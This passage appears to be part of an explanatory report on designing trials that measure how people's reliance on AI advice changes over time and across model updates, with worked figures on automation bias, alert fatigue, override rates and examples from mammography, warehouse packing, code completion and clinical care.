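Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and seeing its advice at first makes people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Full exposure then changes agreement by another 20 points. For alert fatigue only wrong recommendations count, so the change is a fifth of that, or 4 points. Wang and Baiocchi's equations give these long-run results:

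| Habit | True gain in right decisions, AI shown in every case | Estimate, AI shown in a random half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 18 points | 12 points |
| Growing alert fatigue | 3.6 points | 4.8 points |
| Gradual learning | 26 points | 16 points |

In the first row, agreement rises by 30 points with full exposure but only 20 with half. Each extra point of agreement adds 0.6 points of accuracy, because the AI is right in 80% of cases and wrong in 20%.

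Automation bias improves decisions here because the model assumes that users could never tell right advice from wrong and that those who grow more accepting do so equally for both. Real users who stop catching errors they used to notice could make worse decisions, and the trial would then make the AI look better than it is.

When a trial randomizes each case, every person makes decisions both with and without the AI, so differences in skill between people add less random error. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge needed more than about 175 people to estimate the average global effect more accurately than this design, for a habit as strong as the one in the table. For a habit a quarter as strong, it needed about 3,700. But a trial that randomizes each case can't separate the other three effects without further assumptions about how people behave.

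Most trials are much smaller than that. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access. Only two used a stepped-wedge design. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI tool, Elicit, was used to find and screen the papers and to extract the data initially. One of the researchers then checked the results and corrected the entry on repeated use for 36 trials.

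Even a trial that randomizes patients can check for habituation. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested whether alerts about medicines for patients with kidney injury worked less well on clinicians who had already seen many of them, and found no significant difference. But the trial did not randomize how many alerts each clinician saw, so those who had seen the most may have differed in other ways. Staggered starting dates would avoid this problem.

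### When the AI is updated

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the AI stays the same during the trial, which is often unrealistic for commercial systems. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues for trials in which the AI can be updated under the trial's supervision. To separate the effect of an update from changes in users, researchers would also need to directly measure how the AI changed.

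Researchers can separate the user's change from the AI's by running both versions of the AI on the same cases while users see only one. This extends the silent trial, in which an AI makes predictions on live cases without showing them to clinicians. *STEP* (2026) cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

Old cases can serve the same purpose. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial AI for reading mammograms, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers found between screenings, the figure barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. Hospitals may need to repeat such tests on their own patients, since a joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing,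 Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns them not to assume that a new version's benefits will carry over to local practice.

Once researchers know both versions' accuracy, they can use the formula for the override rate to predict the new rate if users kept their habits. Suppose users override 10% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones. If an update raises the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the override rate should fall from 18% to 14%. If it actually falls to 11%, the extra 3-point drop would seem to come from a change in the users. This estimate is rough because the new version's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

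Researchers get better evidence by giving the new version to a random half of users first and comparing the two halves while both versions are running. If they also randomize when people start using the AI, they can compare four groups in the same week. The override rates below are invented.

| Users | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First week with any version | 30% | 22% |
| Six months with the old version | 24% | 19% |

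A company that began with new users on the old version and ended with experienced users on the new one would see its override rate fall from 30% to 19%. If experience is counted first, it accounts for 6 points of the drop and the update for 5. If the update is counted first, it accounts for 8 points and experience for 3. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the update makes less difference to experienced users, so a trial should report all four rates, for new and experienced users on each version.

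Telling users about an update may also change their behaviour, as the experiments with "learning" labels suggest. Researchers could measure this effect by telling only a random half of the updated users about the new version. Users may also fail to notice that a new version is worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that users often keep trusting a system after an update makes it perform worse.

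If updates arrive every few days, staggering each one is impractical. Experiments at Google by Hohnhold and colleagues suggest an alternative. Each day, they showed a new version of the search page to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old one. They compared this sample with people who had been seeing the new version all along. Both groups saw the same page on the same day, so any difference came from their earlier experience. The same method would work for an AI adviser, but only with a large pool of people who normally work without it.

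The log must also record which version produced each recommendation, and a model's public name may not be enough to identify the version. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models. Providers can change a model's instructions or send requests to a different model without changing the name, and none of the companies offered a verifiable way to match the system in use to the one that was tested for safety.

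Finally, researchers need to check whether each override was correct, or at least check a random sample. The sample should include accepted recommendations, to catch the errors that users let through. The results can depend on who judges them. At Penda, physicians' ratings of a sample of visits implied that AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 13%, while ratings by the language model GPT-4.1 implied a reduction of 22%.

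### Studies that have done part of this

*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of an algorithm that recommends box sizes to workers in Alibaba's warehouses. The new version predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed its recommendation in advance. For two weeks in 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 782,360 packages to the old or new version. Among packages where the new version predicted a switch, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% under the new version and 29.5% under the old one. The new version also reduced the average packing time for these packages by 4.5%.

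Because both versions ran at the same time on similar orders, the fall must come from the algorithm and not from workers' growing experience. But the trial randomized packages instead of workers, so it can't show how workers would adapt to using only the new version.

GitHub has a model that suggests code edits, and similarly tests new versions of it against the one already in use. The table shows the relative changes for three releases.

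| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In May, the acceptance rate rose by almost a quarter, but programmers accepted no more suggestions than before. The rate rose mainly because the model made fewer suggestions that they would have rejected. This may have spared them some interruptions, but it doesn't mean that they became more willing to accept any given suggestion.

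GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that aiming for a high acceptance rate can favour short, simple suggestions. The company therefore also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. This count gives some indication of whether programmers were right to accept a suggestion, but not of whether they were right to reject one.

Penda's study combined random assignment, silent running of AI Consult and physicians' verdicts, but Penda released improvements to the tool to all its users at once. If a random half of the users had received the improvements a few weeks later, Korom and colleagues could have estimated how much of the fall in unresolved warnings came from the better tool.
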